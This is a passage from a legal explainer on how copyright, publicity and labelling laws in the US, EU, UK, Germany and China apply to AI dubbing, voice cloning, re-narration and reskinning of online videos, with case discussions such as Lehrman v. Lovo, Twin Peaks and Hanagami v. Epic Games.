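Disguising the original audio, by contrast, can still infringe the copyright in the recording. In a 2000 case about a music service that had converted CDs into MP3 files, a New York judge held that inaudible differences don't turn a copy into an independent recording. Section 114 also leaves the owner in control of versions that alter the recorded sounds, so lowering the pitch of the source creator's narration doesn't make it new. Voice-conversion software is harder to classify because it takes the original recording as input and produces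 another person's voice with the same pauses and emphasis. Courts haven't settled whether its output alters the original sounds or imitates them.

### Cloned voices and *Lehrman v. Lovo*

The leading American ruling on cloned voices is *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), by J. Paul Oetken, a federal judge in New York. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, had sold recordings on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, for $1,200 and $400. According to their complaint, the buyers worked for Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software. They told Lehrman that the recordings were for "research purposes only" and Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements. The actors later heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast. They alleged that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

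Lovo asked Oetken to dismiss the whole case. On 10 July 2025 he dismissed the copyright claims over the clones, because section 114(b) permits imitation, however good the technology. He added that copyright doesn't cover something as abstract as a voice. In a footnote, he left open what would happen if a clone copied an existing recording perfectly, with the same words and sounds.

Sage kept her claim over a piece of her real recording, which Lovo had allegedly played in a presentation to investors and posted on YouTube. Oetken also dismissed the claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its software on the recordings, because the actors hadn't explained what training involved, but he let them amend it.

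The actors did much better under New York's Civil Rights Law. Sections 50 and 51 let living people sue anyone who uses their voice in the state for advertising or trade without their written consent. Lovo argued that the statute protected only real voices. New York had passed a law on digital replicas of dead performers, and HHR Art Law's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), written before the ruling, pointed out that nothing in the statute expressly covered replicas of the living. Oetken rejected Lovo's argument. The state's highest court had held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could count as a person's portrait, and he saw no reason to give voices less protection. Lovo's use of an invented name for the clone didn't help its case.

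The judge also declined to dismiss the claims under the New York statute as late. Such claims expire after one year, but he reasoned that software that keeps producing new clips may be publishing the voice again each time. The same reasoning could apply to a channel that posts a new video in the same cloned voice every week.

This ruling only decided a motion to dismiss, and nobody has proved the actors' account, but it is the best available guide to how courts may treat a clone of the source creator's voice. The clone probably doesn't infringe copyright. In New York, though, using it in a monetised Spanish dub could give the source creator a second claim, which needs no copyright registration.

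A source creator may not always be able to bring both kinds of claim. In 2020 the Second Circuit stopped the rapper 50 Cent from using publicity law against another rapper who had sampled a recording of his voice, because his complaint was really about copying the recording. A source creator may therefore have to rely on copyright if the copy contains their actual narration, but has to rely mainly on other laws if a machine has cloned their voice.

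Many dubbing companies promise paying customers full commercial rights in whatever they generate, and Lovo did too, according to the complaint. That promise is only an agreement between the company and the customer, so it doesn't remove the rights of a person who never agreed to have their voice cloned.

### Voice laws in other places

American protection for voices varies by state. California courts have let performers sue over imitations since *Midler v. Ford* (1988), in which Ford had hired a singer to sound like Bette Midler in a car advertisement. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, explicitly protects any sound, real or simulated, that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice. Anyone who knowingly publishes such a voice without authorisation can be liable, and so can anyone who supplies a tool whose main purpose is to make unauthorised copies of voices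 or likenesses. The act has exceptions for uses such as news, criticism and parody.

In July 2024 the US Copyright Office concluded that state publicity laws were often "written too narrowly to cover all types of digital replica uses" (quoted by HHR Art Law) and recommended a federal law. The main candidate is the NO FAKES Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026). Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the bill would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness and require platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes.

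On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, brought it to the Senate floor, where her fellow Republican Ted Cruz blocked it on his own (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The bill isn't law, so a source creator in a state with weak publicity law still has no general federal claim over a cloned voice.

Denmark is trying to reach a similar result through its Copyright Act. The government published a draft in summer 2025 and then introduced it in parliament as bill L 49. The bill would let people stop others from publishing realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without consent, and this right would last until 50 years after their death. Satire and parody would be exempt. The bill would protect ordinary people as well as performers, so it would also cover source creators who aren't famous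 enough for their voices to have commercial value.

Other countries have relied on older law. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 for two videos that used an AI voice sounding like a well-known German dubbing actor. The court treated the voice as protected by the actor's general right of personality and based the sum on what a licence would have cost.

China's Civil Code protects voices by analogy with portraits. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice artist whose audiobook recordings had been used to make a commercial AI voice. The company that owned the copyright in the recordings had allowed this, but the court held that owning a recording doesn't include the right to clone the speaker's voice. So even a licence from the owner of the Great Fire video might not cover cloning a hired narrator's voice.

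British law gives people no general right in their voice. A well-known creator can sue for passing off if a cloned dub leads people to think the creator made or endorsed it, but someone with a small following will struggle to prove the necessary reputation.

### Labelling an AI dub

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required people who use AI to make or alter a "deep fake" to disclose that they have done so. The act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A Spanish dub in a clone of the source creator's voice fits this definition well, especially if software has also redrawn the creator's lips. A plainly synthetic stock voice over unaltered footage fits less well, although viewers might still believe that the person on screen spoke Spanish.

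The duty doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional activity, but a channel that earns money from its dubs can hardly rely on that exclusion. The duty also covers operators outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works still need a disclosure, though it can be lighter so that it doesn't spoil the work. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though these ceilings were designed for companies much larger than a dubbing channel.

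Since September 2025, China has required people who publish AI-generated material to declare it, and platforms to check for it and label it. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind.

Labelling a video to show how it was made has no bearing on whether the source creator agreed to its use. The preamble to the EU act states that meeting the transparency rules doesn't make a use lawful under other laws. A repurposer who writes "dubbed with AI" under the Great Fire video may therefore satisfy Article 50(4) and still infringe copyright.

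### Who owns the dub

The repurposer faces two obstacles to owning the Spanish version in the United States, and either would probably be enough.

Section 103(a) denies copyright in any part of a work that uses existing material unlawfully. An anthology with one unlawfully used poem can therefore keep its copyright in the selection of the others. But a translation uses the borrowed material in every sentence. According to the 1976 committee report, an unauthorised translation of a novel "could not be copyrighted at all."

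A federal court in California applied the rule strictly in *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989). Timothy Anderson wrote an outline for a fourth *Rocky* film without permission and later accused the makers of *Rocky IV* of copying it. The court held that he had no copyright in any part of the outline, because Sylvester Stallone's characters pervaded it. A repurposer who spends days polishing the Spanish narration without permission is in much the same position as Anderson. If the use is lawful, for instance because it is fair use, section 103(a) doesn't bar copyright in the narration.

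The second obstacle is that copyright requires a human author. In its January 2025 report on AI and copyright, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. In 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which the claimant had named his machine as the sole author of a picture. Asking a model to "translate this into Spanish" involves minimal creative contribution, and choosing a stock voice adds very little. Someone who substantially rewrites the machine's draft can be the author of the changes, but section 103(a) denies those changes copyright protection if the dub is unlicensed.

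The human-authorship rule does less harm to a source creator who dubs their own video. The Copyright Office accepted that people who feed their own work into an AI tool keep their rights in whatever part of it remains perceptible in the output. The Spanish dub carries over the source creator's script, so copying the dub also copies the script. If a second repurposer dubs the first one's Spanish version into Portuguese, the source creator can object to both.

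Other legal systems give translators more protection. In Germany, a translation that is creative enough in its own right can have copyright even if the translator lacked permission. The translator can then act against people who copy it but still can't publish it without the original author's consent. German law also requires a human creator, so this helps a human translator more than someone who used a machine to translate. British legislation unusually treats whoever arranged for a computer to generate a text as its author. Even if that rule covers a machine-made Spanish script, it doesn't give the repurposer a licence to use the English script.

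### Dubs that the source creator controls

YouTube now offers creators free, lawful dubbing of their own videos. Its terms give it a licence to adapt uploaded videos in order to run the service, so it doesn't need a new agreement for each translation. The feature began as Aloud, a Google project launched in March 2022 with Spanish and Portuguese. YouTube opened it to everyone in February 2026.

YouTube's *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing* puts the number of supported languages at 27, but dubbing isn't available between every pair. According to Google's *Use automatic dubbing*, a help page for creators, English videos can be dubbed into 20 languages, including Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Ukrainian. Videos in most other languages can be dubbed only into English, but Spanish videos can also be dubbed into Arabic or Portuguese.

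The feature is on by default for eligible channels, so the creator of the Great Fire video may have a Spanish track without having done anything. Creators can check a dub's transcript before publishing it, delete the dub, or switch the feature off, but they can't edit the dub itself. YouTube can reproduce the original speaker's pitch and intonation in eight languages, and it is testing software that matches the speaker's lips to the new words. YouTube may refuse to dub a video that lasts more than two hours, has very little speech or contains copyrighted content.

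In December 2025, more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of automatically dubbed video, according to YouTube. PPC Land's *YouTube auto dubbing tops 6M daily viewers, expands to 27 languages* (2026) reports that millions of channels use the feature. Both figures come from the company, and Rijo notes that nobody has audited them independently.

Creators who want a better translation can use multi-language audio, which lets them upload their own dubbed tracks to an existing video. Google's *Add Multi-language features to your videos* says that only some creators have access so far. Those who added such tracks got over 25% of their watch time from views in languages other than the video's main one. Rijo reports that views of British chef Jamie Oliver's channel tripled during the trial of human-recorded tracks. Meta's comparable tool for Facebook and Instagram clones the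 creator's own voice and labels the result, but creators have to turn it on.

Each of these tools makes an unlicensed dub harder to defend, because the dub competes with a translation that the source creator offers or could easily offer. The tools don't give anyone else a licence to the video. If a repurposer uploads the English Great Fire video to another channel and lets YouTube dub it there, the upload already infringes, and the automatic Spanish track doesn't change that.

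A repurposer who is good at Spanish could instead offer the source creator a finished Spanish audio track. YouTube accepts an audio-only file of roughly the same length as the video, so the creator could add it to the original upload, and both languages would share one page and one view count. The repurposer would need an agreement about payment, since the advertising income would go to the source creator's channel.

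## Retelling the video in new words

A translated dub repeats everything the source creator said. A re-narration in the same language can repeat all of it, parts of it, or only the facts, and it stops infringing at some point along that range. Copyright protects fiction more broadly than factual work, so a fictional example is needed alongside the Great Fire video.

Suppose another source creator makes a ten-minute short film called *The Standing Order*. In it, a baker gets a phone order every morning for a birthday cake for a girl named Ines, who is ten years older each time. The baker starts hiding small presents in the cake boxes, such as a hair ribbon and a brooch. On the eighth day, an old woman walks into the shop wearing all of them.

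The table shows the likely result in the United States if the person retelling the video uses new pictures and has neither permission nor an exception such as fair use.

| What the re-narration keeps | Great Fire video | *The Standing Order* |
|---|---|---|
| Every word, in a new voice | Infringes | Infringes |
| The order, examples and jokes, in new words | Probably infringes | Almost certainly infringes |
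| The main events, in a summary | Lawful, unless it copies an original structure | Probably infringes if it gives most of the plot |
| Only the facts | Lawful | No equivalent, because the film's events are invented; only the basic idea is free |

### The same words in a new voice

NPR, the American public radio network, investigated two TikTok accounts of this kind in July 2025. It reported that in one video, a realistic AI character explained to the camera a false rumour that incinerators were being installed at Alligator Alcatraz, a detention centre in Florida. Another account had posted exactly the same words days earlier. The copy drew more than 200,000 views.

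Ali Palmer, a creator in Dallas, posted a video about a man who jumped from a Disney cruise ship to rescue his child. She was used to spam accounts reposting her videos in full, but this time an AI character recited her script.

Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the videos through a forensic tool for NPR and concluded that AI had made them. He said deepfakes usually borrow a famous face to sell something, and that stealing an ordinary person's words was new. Darren Linvill of Clemson University noticed that the voice changed from video to video, even though the speaker was supposed to be the same person. The two accounts had only about 10,000 followers each but had collected millions of views. NPR couldn't find out who ran the accounts.

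Palmer said she had reported copies of her videos to TikTok and nothing happened. NPR found no TikTok rule against copying a video with AI, only a requirement to label realistic AI content. TikTok didn't answer NPR's questions, but labels appeared on the two accounts' videos after the story came out.

Palmer has a strong copyright case because the copy repeats her recorded words exactly. But copyright doesn't protect facts, and American courts treat a claim as fact if its author presents it as true, even if it turns out to be false. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in *Corbello v. Valli* (2020), a dispute over the musical *Jersey Boys* and a band member's autobiography. The TikTok accounts could therefore have spread the same rumour in their own words without infringing Palmer's copyright.

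People also turn written articles into AI-narrated videos. The Law Society of Ireland's *Journalist accuses Google of copyright theft* (2025) reports that Rob McGibbon wrote about his estrangement from his late father for the *Daily Mail*. Within hours, a YouTube channel had an AI narrator read out the entire article, roughly 2,000 words, in a 14-minute video. The video showed childhood photographs that McGibbon had supplied to the newspaper for a single use. The narrator also called the feud "violent", which McGibbon said was absurd because he hadn't seen his father for 25 years.

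### Close paraphrase

Replacing the words doesn't avoid infringement if the new ones follow the old ones closely. In *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), a biographer paraphrased J. D. Salinger's unpublished letters to avoid quoting them. Salinger had written that a politician looked like a man who "makes his wife keep a scrapbook for him", and the biographer changed the scrapbook to an album of press cuttings. The Second Circuit counted paraphrases like this as copying and blocked the book.

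Language models are very good at this kind of rewriting. A model might turn "London went to bed built of timber and woke up as kindling" into "The city fell asleep in wooden houses and opened its eyes as firewood." The new line keeps the image and the joke but almost none of the words. One such sentence might be too little to infringe, but rewriting all 1,500 words of a script this way, with the same examples in the same order, probably does infringe.

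In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun*, the case about English abstracts of Japanese business news, the Second Circuit explained that a rewrite takes no protected expression if it presents the facts "in a different arrangement, with a different sentence structure and different phrasing." A model that rewrites a transcript line by line changes the phrasing and often the sentence structure, but it keeps the original arrangement.

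An AI rewrite may also leave whole sentences unchanged. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) describes a suit by news publishers against Cohere, a company whose AI model summarises articles. Cohere argued that the model put facts into new and original sentences. But of the 75 examples the publishers filed, 50 repeated articles verbatim and 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon let the claim go forward because whole paragraphs had been pasted into the output. She decided only that the claim was plausible, but anyone who republishes an AI rewrite of a video without comparing it with the transcript runs the same risk.

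Platforms' matching systems compare sound and pictures, so they usually miss a reworded script, but a court can compare the two texts. It may also see the prompt, and "rewrite this so it doesn't get flagged" is direct evidence of copying. Transcription errors can also reveal copying. If the speech-recognition software heard "Farriner" as "Farmer" and the new narrator blames a Mr Farmer, the script's origin is hard to deny.

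### What a court removes before it compares

Nobody owns the facts and theories in the Great Fire video, so a court first sets them aside. It also removes stock elements, such as a map with a spreading red stain, and sentences that hardly anyone could put differently, like "The fire started in a bakery in Pudding Lane". The creator's own expression remains, including any original selection and arrangement of the facts.

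Copyright gives limited protection to selection and arrangement. If the Great Fire video runs backwards through a dozen chosen stops, a summary that keeps all twelve in that order could infringe even if every sentence is new. A summary that keeps three or four of them and adds others probably wouldn't. In *Key Publications v. Chinatown Today* (1991), the Second Circuit protected a directory of Chinese-American businesses because its compiler had used judgement in choosing the entries. The court still ruled for a rival directory because its selection was different and much smaller, even though about three-quarters of its listings also appeared in hers. The Ninth Circuit calls some protection of this kind "thin", meaning only a nearly identical copy infringes.

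Much less of *The Standing Order* is excluded from the comparison. Anyone may film a story about a person who ages ten years a day, and nobody owns the kindly shopkeeper as a type. But the creator invented the telephone orders, the hidden presents and the old woman wearing them, and together they are expression. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the publisher of a quiz book about the sitcom *Seinfeld* argued that its questions only tested facts. The Second Circuit answered that the show's writers had invented those "facts". Asking a language model to extract only the facts therefore works for the Great Fire video but not for the film.

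### Retelling a plot

The leading case on plot summaries is *Twin Peaks Productions, Inc. v. Publications International, Ltd* (Newman, 1993). The defendant published a 128-page guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*. Forty-six of those pages retold the first eight episodes, with every plot twist in its original order, and the publisher admitted taking 89 lines of dialogue.

Judge Jon Newman, writing for the Second Circuit, held that the dialogue alone was enough for substantial similarity. He added that the detailed retelling would almost certainly have been enough too. The court didn't need the second point to decide the case, but it matters more to re-narration because it would apply even to a recap that quotes nothing.

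The publisher also argued that it had never seen the scripts. Newman replied that watching the programmes on television gave the publisher access to the same expression. Someone who repurposes a film by watching it and taking notes, without downloading anything, may avoid the law on circumvention but can still copy the plot.

Newman also rejected fair use. A critic may briefly describe a plot to discuss it, but this guide went far beyond that, and someone who had missed an episode could read it instead of renting the tape. The publisher had to pay $120,000 in statutory damages, or $15,000 per episode. A channel that recaps a whole series could therefore face a separate award for every episode.

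The current US statute lists abridgments among derivative works, so the copyright owner controls them. Many people assume that shortening a work makes it their own, and this was once close to the law. In 1740 an English judge treated a genuine abridgment as a new book, and the American judge Joseph Story took a similar view in 1841.

### AI summaries in the OpenAI litigation

Judge Sidney Stein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York treated fact and fiction differently in two rulings. In the first, in April 2025, he permanently dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organisation, over ChatGPT's and Microsoft Copilot's detailed, mostly bullet-point summaries of its articles. The summaries arranged the facts differently and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

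The second ruling, on 27 October 2025, concerned claims by book authors including George R. R. Martin that OpenAI infringed their copyrights through ChatGPT's output. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that Stein relied on two outputs about Martin's novels, a summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for a sequel. Loeb & Loeb quotes his finding that an observer could easily consider the summary substantially similar because it worked by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original." Stein accepted that the summary left out many plot twists, but IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes him calling such summaries attempts at "abridgment or condensation" of protected elements.

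In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, the law professor Matthew Sag calls the ruling an assault on the distinction between idea and expression and warns that it threatens thousands of Wikipedia entries. According to his figures, reported in Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs*, the novel has 694 pages, ChatGPT's summary has fewer than 580 words, and Wikipedia's plot summary has about 800. Tech Policy Press' *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* quotes his argument that an ordinary observer wouldn't find such a short text substantially similar to "a fully realized novel."

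Sag's argument is the stronger one for Martin's novel. A summary with less than one word per page can't contain much of what Martin wrote, and the *Twin Peaks* guide was far more detailed. Stein also decided only that the authors could continue their suit, and expressed no view on fair use. On 4 September, OpenAI filed a *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), asking him to decide the case in its favour without a trial.

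Sag's argument is much less helpful to someone retelling a short film. Reading 580 words aloud takes about four minutes at a normal pace, which is long enough to describe every scene of *The Standing Order*, including the ending. A summary of that length would therefore resemble the *Twin Peaks* guide more than ChatGPT's summary of Martin. A 580-word summary of a video about the Great Fire would consist mostly of facts.

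### A drama in 382 still frames

Many recaps on video platforms keep pictures from the original under the new narration. The Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories* describes a case the court handled that involved an unusual version. A website that promised users a good film in ten minutes showed the first episode of the television drama *Eternal Love* as 382 screenshots, each with a line of new text at the bottom. The picture changed every five or eight seconds, so the slideshow would have taken at least half an hour.

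The operator argued that using stills instead of video was fair. The court disagreed, because copyright covers any original part of a work and the screenshots were original parts of the drama. Quoting a work to introduce or discuss it is lawful in China, but this collection revealed the main plot and key scenes, so people could look at it instead of watching the episode. The owner of the online rights claimed 500,000 yuan and received 30,000.

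Chinese courts often ask whether a recap substantially substitutes for the original. The question arises with documentaries as well as drama. Mondaq's *Exploring Copyright Law Issues in Film Clip Commentaries* describes a 2025 case about 21 videos compiled from clips of the documentary *Life Matters*. Copyright protects a documentary's footage as expression, but not the facts it presents. In Japan, posting condensed films on YouTube has led to prosecutions and, in November 2022, a civil judgment.

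### Is paraphrasing research ordinary journalism?

Journalists and teachers retell other people's research every day. A history teacher who watches the Great Fire video and then explains the fire to a class has done nothing wrong, and it's fair to ask why a YouTube channel should be treated differently. Techdirt similarly complains that the *Game of Thrones* ruling would outlaw many book reports, and that fair use does little to help people who can't afford to litigate.

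Copyright law largely permits retelling factual material in new words. In *Miller v. Universal* (1981), a reporter spent months researching a kidnapping for a book, and a television film then drew heavily on the book. The reporter won at trial, but the Fifth Circuit threw out the verdict because the judge had told the jury that copyright protects research. It ordered a new trial because the film might still have copied the reporter's expression.

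Journalism is no defence to copying a source's expression. In *Wainwright v. Wall Street Transcript* (1977), a newspaper published abstracts of a brokerage firm's research reports and called this news coverage. The Second Circuit ruled against the newspaper because the abstracts copied the analysts' wording almost verbatim and replaced the reports for readers.

A repurposer who wants only the facts can have one person or program list them, then check the list against other sources and write a script from it without looking at the transcript. This takes the source creator's wording out of the process. The repurposer should also reorder the list, since it can carry over an original arrangement. No court has ruled on this method for AI scripts, but it follows directly from the cases on facts.

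European courts make roughly the same distinction. The English Court of Appeal held in 2007 that Dan Brown's novel *The Da Vinci Code* had not infringed copyright in an earlier book of speculative history by using its central theme. In 1980, an English judge had ruled against a novelist who took characters, incidents and even wording from a history of a supposedly holy spear. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2010, in a case about a website's short abstracts of newspaper book reviews, that summarising a review in new words is generally lawful, but that an abstract consisting mainly of the critic's most striking phrases can infringe.

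### Plagiarism and infringement

Plagiarism means presenting someone else's work or ideas as one's own. Infringement means using protected expression without permission or a legal exception. Suppose the source creator found a forgotten letter about the fire in an archive. A repurposer who reports the discovery in new words and takes credit for it has plagiarised but not infringed. Naming the script's author at the start of the video avoids plagiarism, but reading out the whole script without permission is still infringement.

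Universities punish plagiarism even when it doesn't infringe copyright. *著作权侵权面面观* (雷, 2023), a lecture at Sichuan University, explains that copyright protects the original expression of an academic view but not the view itself. Using the view without citing it is still academic misconduct under Chinese education ministry rules that took effect in 2016.

American law gives victims of plagiarism little protection. After the copyright in an old television series about the Second World War expired, a company called Dastar edited the series and sold it as its own production. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court held that federal trademark law didn't require Dastar to credit the original makers.

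A narrow "hot news" exception, mainly in New York, lets a news gatherer sue a competitor that takes time-sensitive facts and sells them as its own reporting. The gatherer must show that this threatens the existence of its service. In his April 2025 ruling, Stein dismissed hot-news claims by *The New York Times* and other newspapers partly because the prompts in their examples had named the articles, so nobody was passing the reporting off as their own. The exception doesn't cover facts about a 360-year-old fire. A channel that retells a local reporter's scoop within the hour, without credit, comes closer to hot-news liability, but few source creators could prove that one copier threatens their survival.

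## Keeping the footage but replacing the person or the visual style

Someone who re-narrates a factual video can stay within the law by taking only the facts. That is harder with reskinning, because the copier wants to keep what made the original popular, usually the performance, timing and setting. The copier may be tempted to argue that nothing of the original video remains because AI generated every pixel.

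### How video-to-video tools work

A video-to-video tool takes a source video and a picture or written description of what should appear instead. It typically first reduces each source frame to a guide, such as a stick figure marking the person's joints, a map of how far away each object is, or a drawing of the outlines. A generative model then starts from random noise and cleans it up in small steps until the frames match both the guide and the new character. It processes many frames together, which keeps the character's face and clothes consistent.

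How much of the original remains depends on the tool and its settings. Wan-Animate, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025 for anyone to download, has two modes. One keeps the source background and replaces the person with a new character, matching the lighting. The other transfers only the person's movements and facial expressions to a character in a separate picture, so the original background disappears. Restyling tools redraw the entire frame, for instance as a watercolour, but follow the original outlines. With any of these methods, the user can add the original soundtrack to the new video.

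If the tool runs on a company's website, uploading the source video makes another copy of the whole work before the model generates any output.

### Is a video new if every pixel is new?

Under American law, a copy can infringe without containing any piece of the original. For *String of Puppies*, the artist Jeff Koons gave craftsmen a photograph of a couple holding eight puppies and told them to reproduce it in painted wood. The Second Circuit held in *Rogers v. Koons* (1992) that the sculpture infringed the photographer's copyright.

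The defence that a new version only imitates the original would work better for sound recordings, because section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act allows people to imitate them. Congress wrote no such rule for pictures, so redrawing a video frame by frame is still copying. American courts don't appear to have decided a case about replacing the person or visual style in a video yet, but the law they would apply is old and fairly stable.

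Suppose a repurposer replaces the presenter of the Great Fire video with a rabbit in a 17th-century wig and keeps everything else. The table shows what American copyright protects in the remaining parts.

| What the rabbit version keeps | Protection in the United States |
|---|---|
| Framing, camera angles and lighting | Protected in combination, though weakly if the camera just stood on a tripod |
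| Order and length of the shots | Protected as part of the creator's edit |
| Script | Strongly protected, apart from the facts |
| Original narration audio | Protected as part of the audiovisual work |
| Background music | Two further copyrights, which other people own |
| The presenter's gestures | Not protected on their own, unless they amount to choreography |
| The streets of London | Free for anyone to film |

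### Composition and style

In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright protects the way a photographer combines pose, lighting and angle, but not any one of those choices alone. A photographer had sued over his famous picture of Michael Jordan leaping towards a basketball hoop, after Nike staged its own photograph of Jordan in a similar leap. Nike won because its version differed in the position of Jordan's limbs, the background and the placing of the hoop.

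Someone who films their own version of a video therefore has a reasonable chance of avoiding infringement. A reskin is riskier because it follows the source frame by frame and often changes only the person. The two videos are then nearly identical, so even thin copyright protection may be enough to support an infringement claim. It is less likely to be enough if the tool has also replaced the room and the repurposer has changed the music.

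English law reaches a similar result. In 2012, a London judge considered a tea company's version of a photograph showing a red bus crossing Westminster Bridge against a black-and-white background. The company had assembled its version from different photographs, but the judge found infringement because the new picture reproduced the original's composition and contrast.

Copyright does not protect a general style such as watercolour, film noir or the look of a Japanese animation studio. A repurposer who turns the Great Fire video into soft hand-drawn animation does not infringe the studio's copyright merely by imitating its style, but the source creator still has a claim over the script and the shots. Using Bugs Bunny as the replacement character can add a claim from the film studio that owns him, which the repurposer can avoid by designing an original rabbit.

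Style also becomes harder to separate from expression when it comes from one particular work. Saul Steinberg drew a well-known *New Yorker* cover of the world as seen from Manhattan, and Columbia Pictures imitated it for a film poster. In 1987, a New York judge found infringement because the poster had copied the cover's layout and details as well as its sketchy style. The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) quotes an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who similarly said in a case about the pastiche exception that even stylistic elements borrowed from a single work "could still be regarded as original, especially when combined".

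### Short dances after *Hanagami*

In many short videos the dance matters more than the camera work. The main American ruling on short dances is the Ninth Circuit's *Hanagami v. Epic Games, Inc* (Paez, 2023). Kyle Hanagami, a choreographer, had posted a five-minute dance to Charlie Puth's song "How Long" on YouTube. Epic Games later sold players of its video game *Fortnite* an animation called "It's Complicated" for the equivalent of five dollars. The animation made a player's character dance for sixteen counts, and Hanagami alleged that four of them, lasting two seconds, were his.

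Epic's animation showed a digital character performing the steps to a different tune, so it closely resembles a reskin that keeps only the movement.

The trial judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that a dance consists of unprotected poses and that Epic had taken only a small part of this one. Judge Richard Paez, writing for the appeals court, disagreed on both points. He wrote that reducing a dance to poses was like reducing music to notes. Anyone may use a single movement, such as a plié, but copyright can protect how a choreographer selects and arranges movements, including their timing, transitions and pauses.

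Hanagami had repeated the four counts with the song's chorus and called them the most recognisable part of his work, so a jury could find them important even though they are brief. The rule that simple routines get no protection had also helped Epic, but Paez wrote that "short does not always equate to simple."

That rule still excludes many TikTok dances. The US Copyright Office doesn't register social dances, a few celebratory end-zone movements in American football, or spelling "USA" with one's arms. A dance designed for the public to join in is also less likely to qualify than a fast routine for trained dancers.

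The ruling only revived Hanagami's suit. World IP Review's *Epic Games shakes off dance dispute over Fortnite moves* (2024) reports that the parties settled on 12 February 2024. According to Justia's *Choreographer Settles Copyright Lawsuit Concerning Fortnite Dance Emote*, the dismissal was with prejudice, so Hanagami can't bring the same claim again. No court will therefore decide whether Epic infringed.

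Hanagami's registration covered the choreography but not the music or the video. That was enough against Epic, but a creator who wants to sue an American reskinner over framing and editing needs a registration that covers the audiovisual work. Creators who perform somebody else's dance own no rights in the steps, although they may own the footage.

### Recognisable elements in European law

The Court of Justice of the European Union restated its test for copyright infringement in December 2025 in *Mio/konektra*, two joined cases about dining tables and modular shelving. According to its press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), national courts must look for creative elements of the protected work that reappear recognisably in the other one. It is irrelevant whether the two objects make the same overall visual impression.

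Applying a furniture judgment to video requires some inference, but the test seems to favour the claimant in a reskinning case. A rabbit in a wig gives the Great Fire video a very different overall impression, but that would help the repurposer little if the creator's shots and edit remain recognisable.

What people recognise matters, though. The guitarist Sophie Burrell told Borg that she recognised her own video in less than a second, even with an AI character in her place, because the camera angle, room, guitar and movements were identical. Sternlicht (2024) reports in the American business magazine *Fortune* that an Instagram account under the name Elizabeth Reid had earlier used Ashley Suarez's images with a different face. Viewers alerted Suarez because they recognised her parents' home. A recognisable room is excellent evidence of copying, but it may not be enough for infringement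 because it isn't necessarily a creative choice.

Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art?* criticises the court for not saying whose perception determines what is recognisable. The test seems to come from a case about sampling a sound recording, where the right at issue protects investment and doesn't depend on creativity. This objection is fair, and national courts will have to settle the question. Mondaq describes the first German ruling to apply the test, in a Düsseldorf case about the Fender Stratocaster guitar.

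British courts needn't follow the EU's new recognisability test. Mishcon de Reya's *Have the copyright tables turned?* (2026) treats the test as an addition to the EU framework and a reminder that UK and EU copyright law have diverged since Brexit. A British judge would still ask whether the reskinned video copied a substantial part of the source video.

EU law also protects people whose clips involve hardly any creative choices, because the film producer's right in the recording covers even a bedroom video shot on a fixed phone. If the tool keeps the real background or soundtrack, the reskinned video probably copies that recording. The law is unsettled on whether a completely redrawn picture also copies it.

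### Face-swap templates in China

Chinese courts have decided the cases closest to reskinning. Several apps in China sell templates, which are ready-made clips in which software replaces the performer's face with the user's. The user appears to be dancing or modelling in a professional video, and the person who made the video may not know it is being used.

In 2024, a court in Shanghai's Jiading district ruled for a creator whose short videos an app had offered in this way. The operator argued that face-swapping had produced something different. The court found that the scenes, camera work and movements were essentially the same and that changing part of the picture didn't make it a new work. It awarded the creator a few thousand yuan.

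In June 2024, the Beijing Internet Court rejected a portrait-rights claim by two women against another face-swap app. The women had modelled in short videos in a traditional Chinese style. The app's templates kept their make-up, hairstyles, clothes and movements, but the court held that viewers couldn't identify them once their faces were gone. But the women won on a separate ground, because the company had processed their facial data to replace the faces without their consent.

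Removing the face therefore makes very little difference to the video's owner, but it can destroy the main claim of the person who appears in it. This distinction matters a great deal to a hired dancer or model who owns none of the footage, but not to creators who film themselves and own the result.

### Likeness without a face

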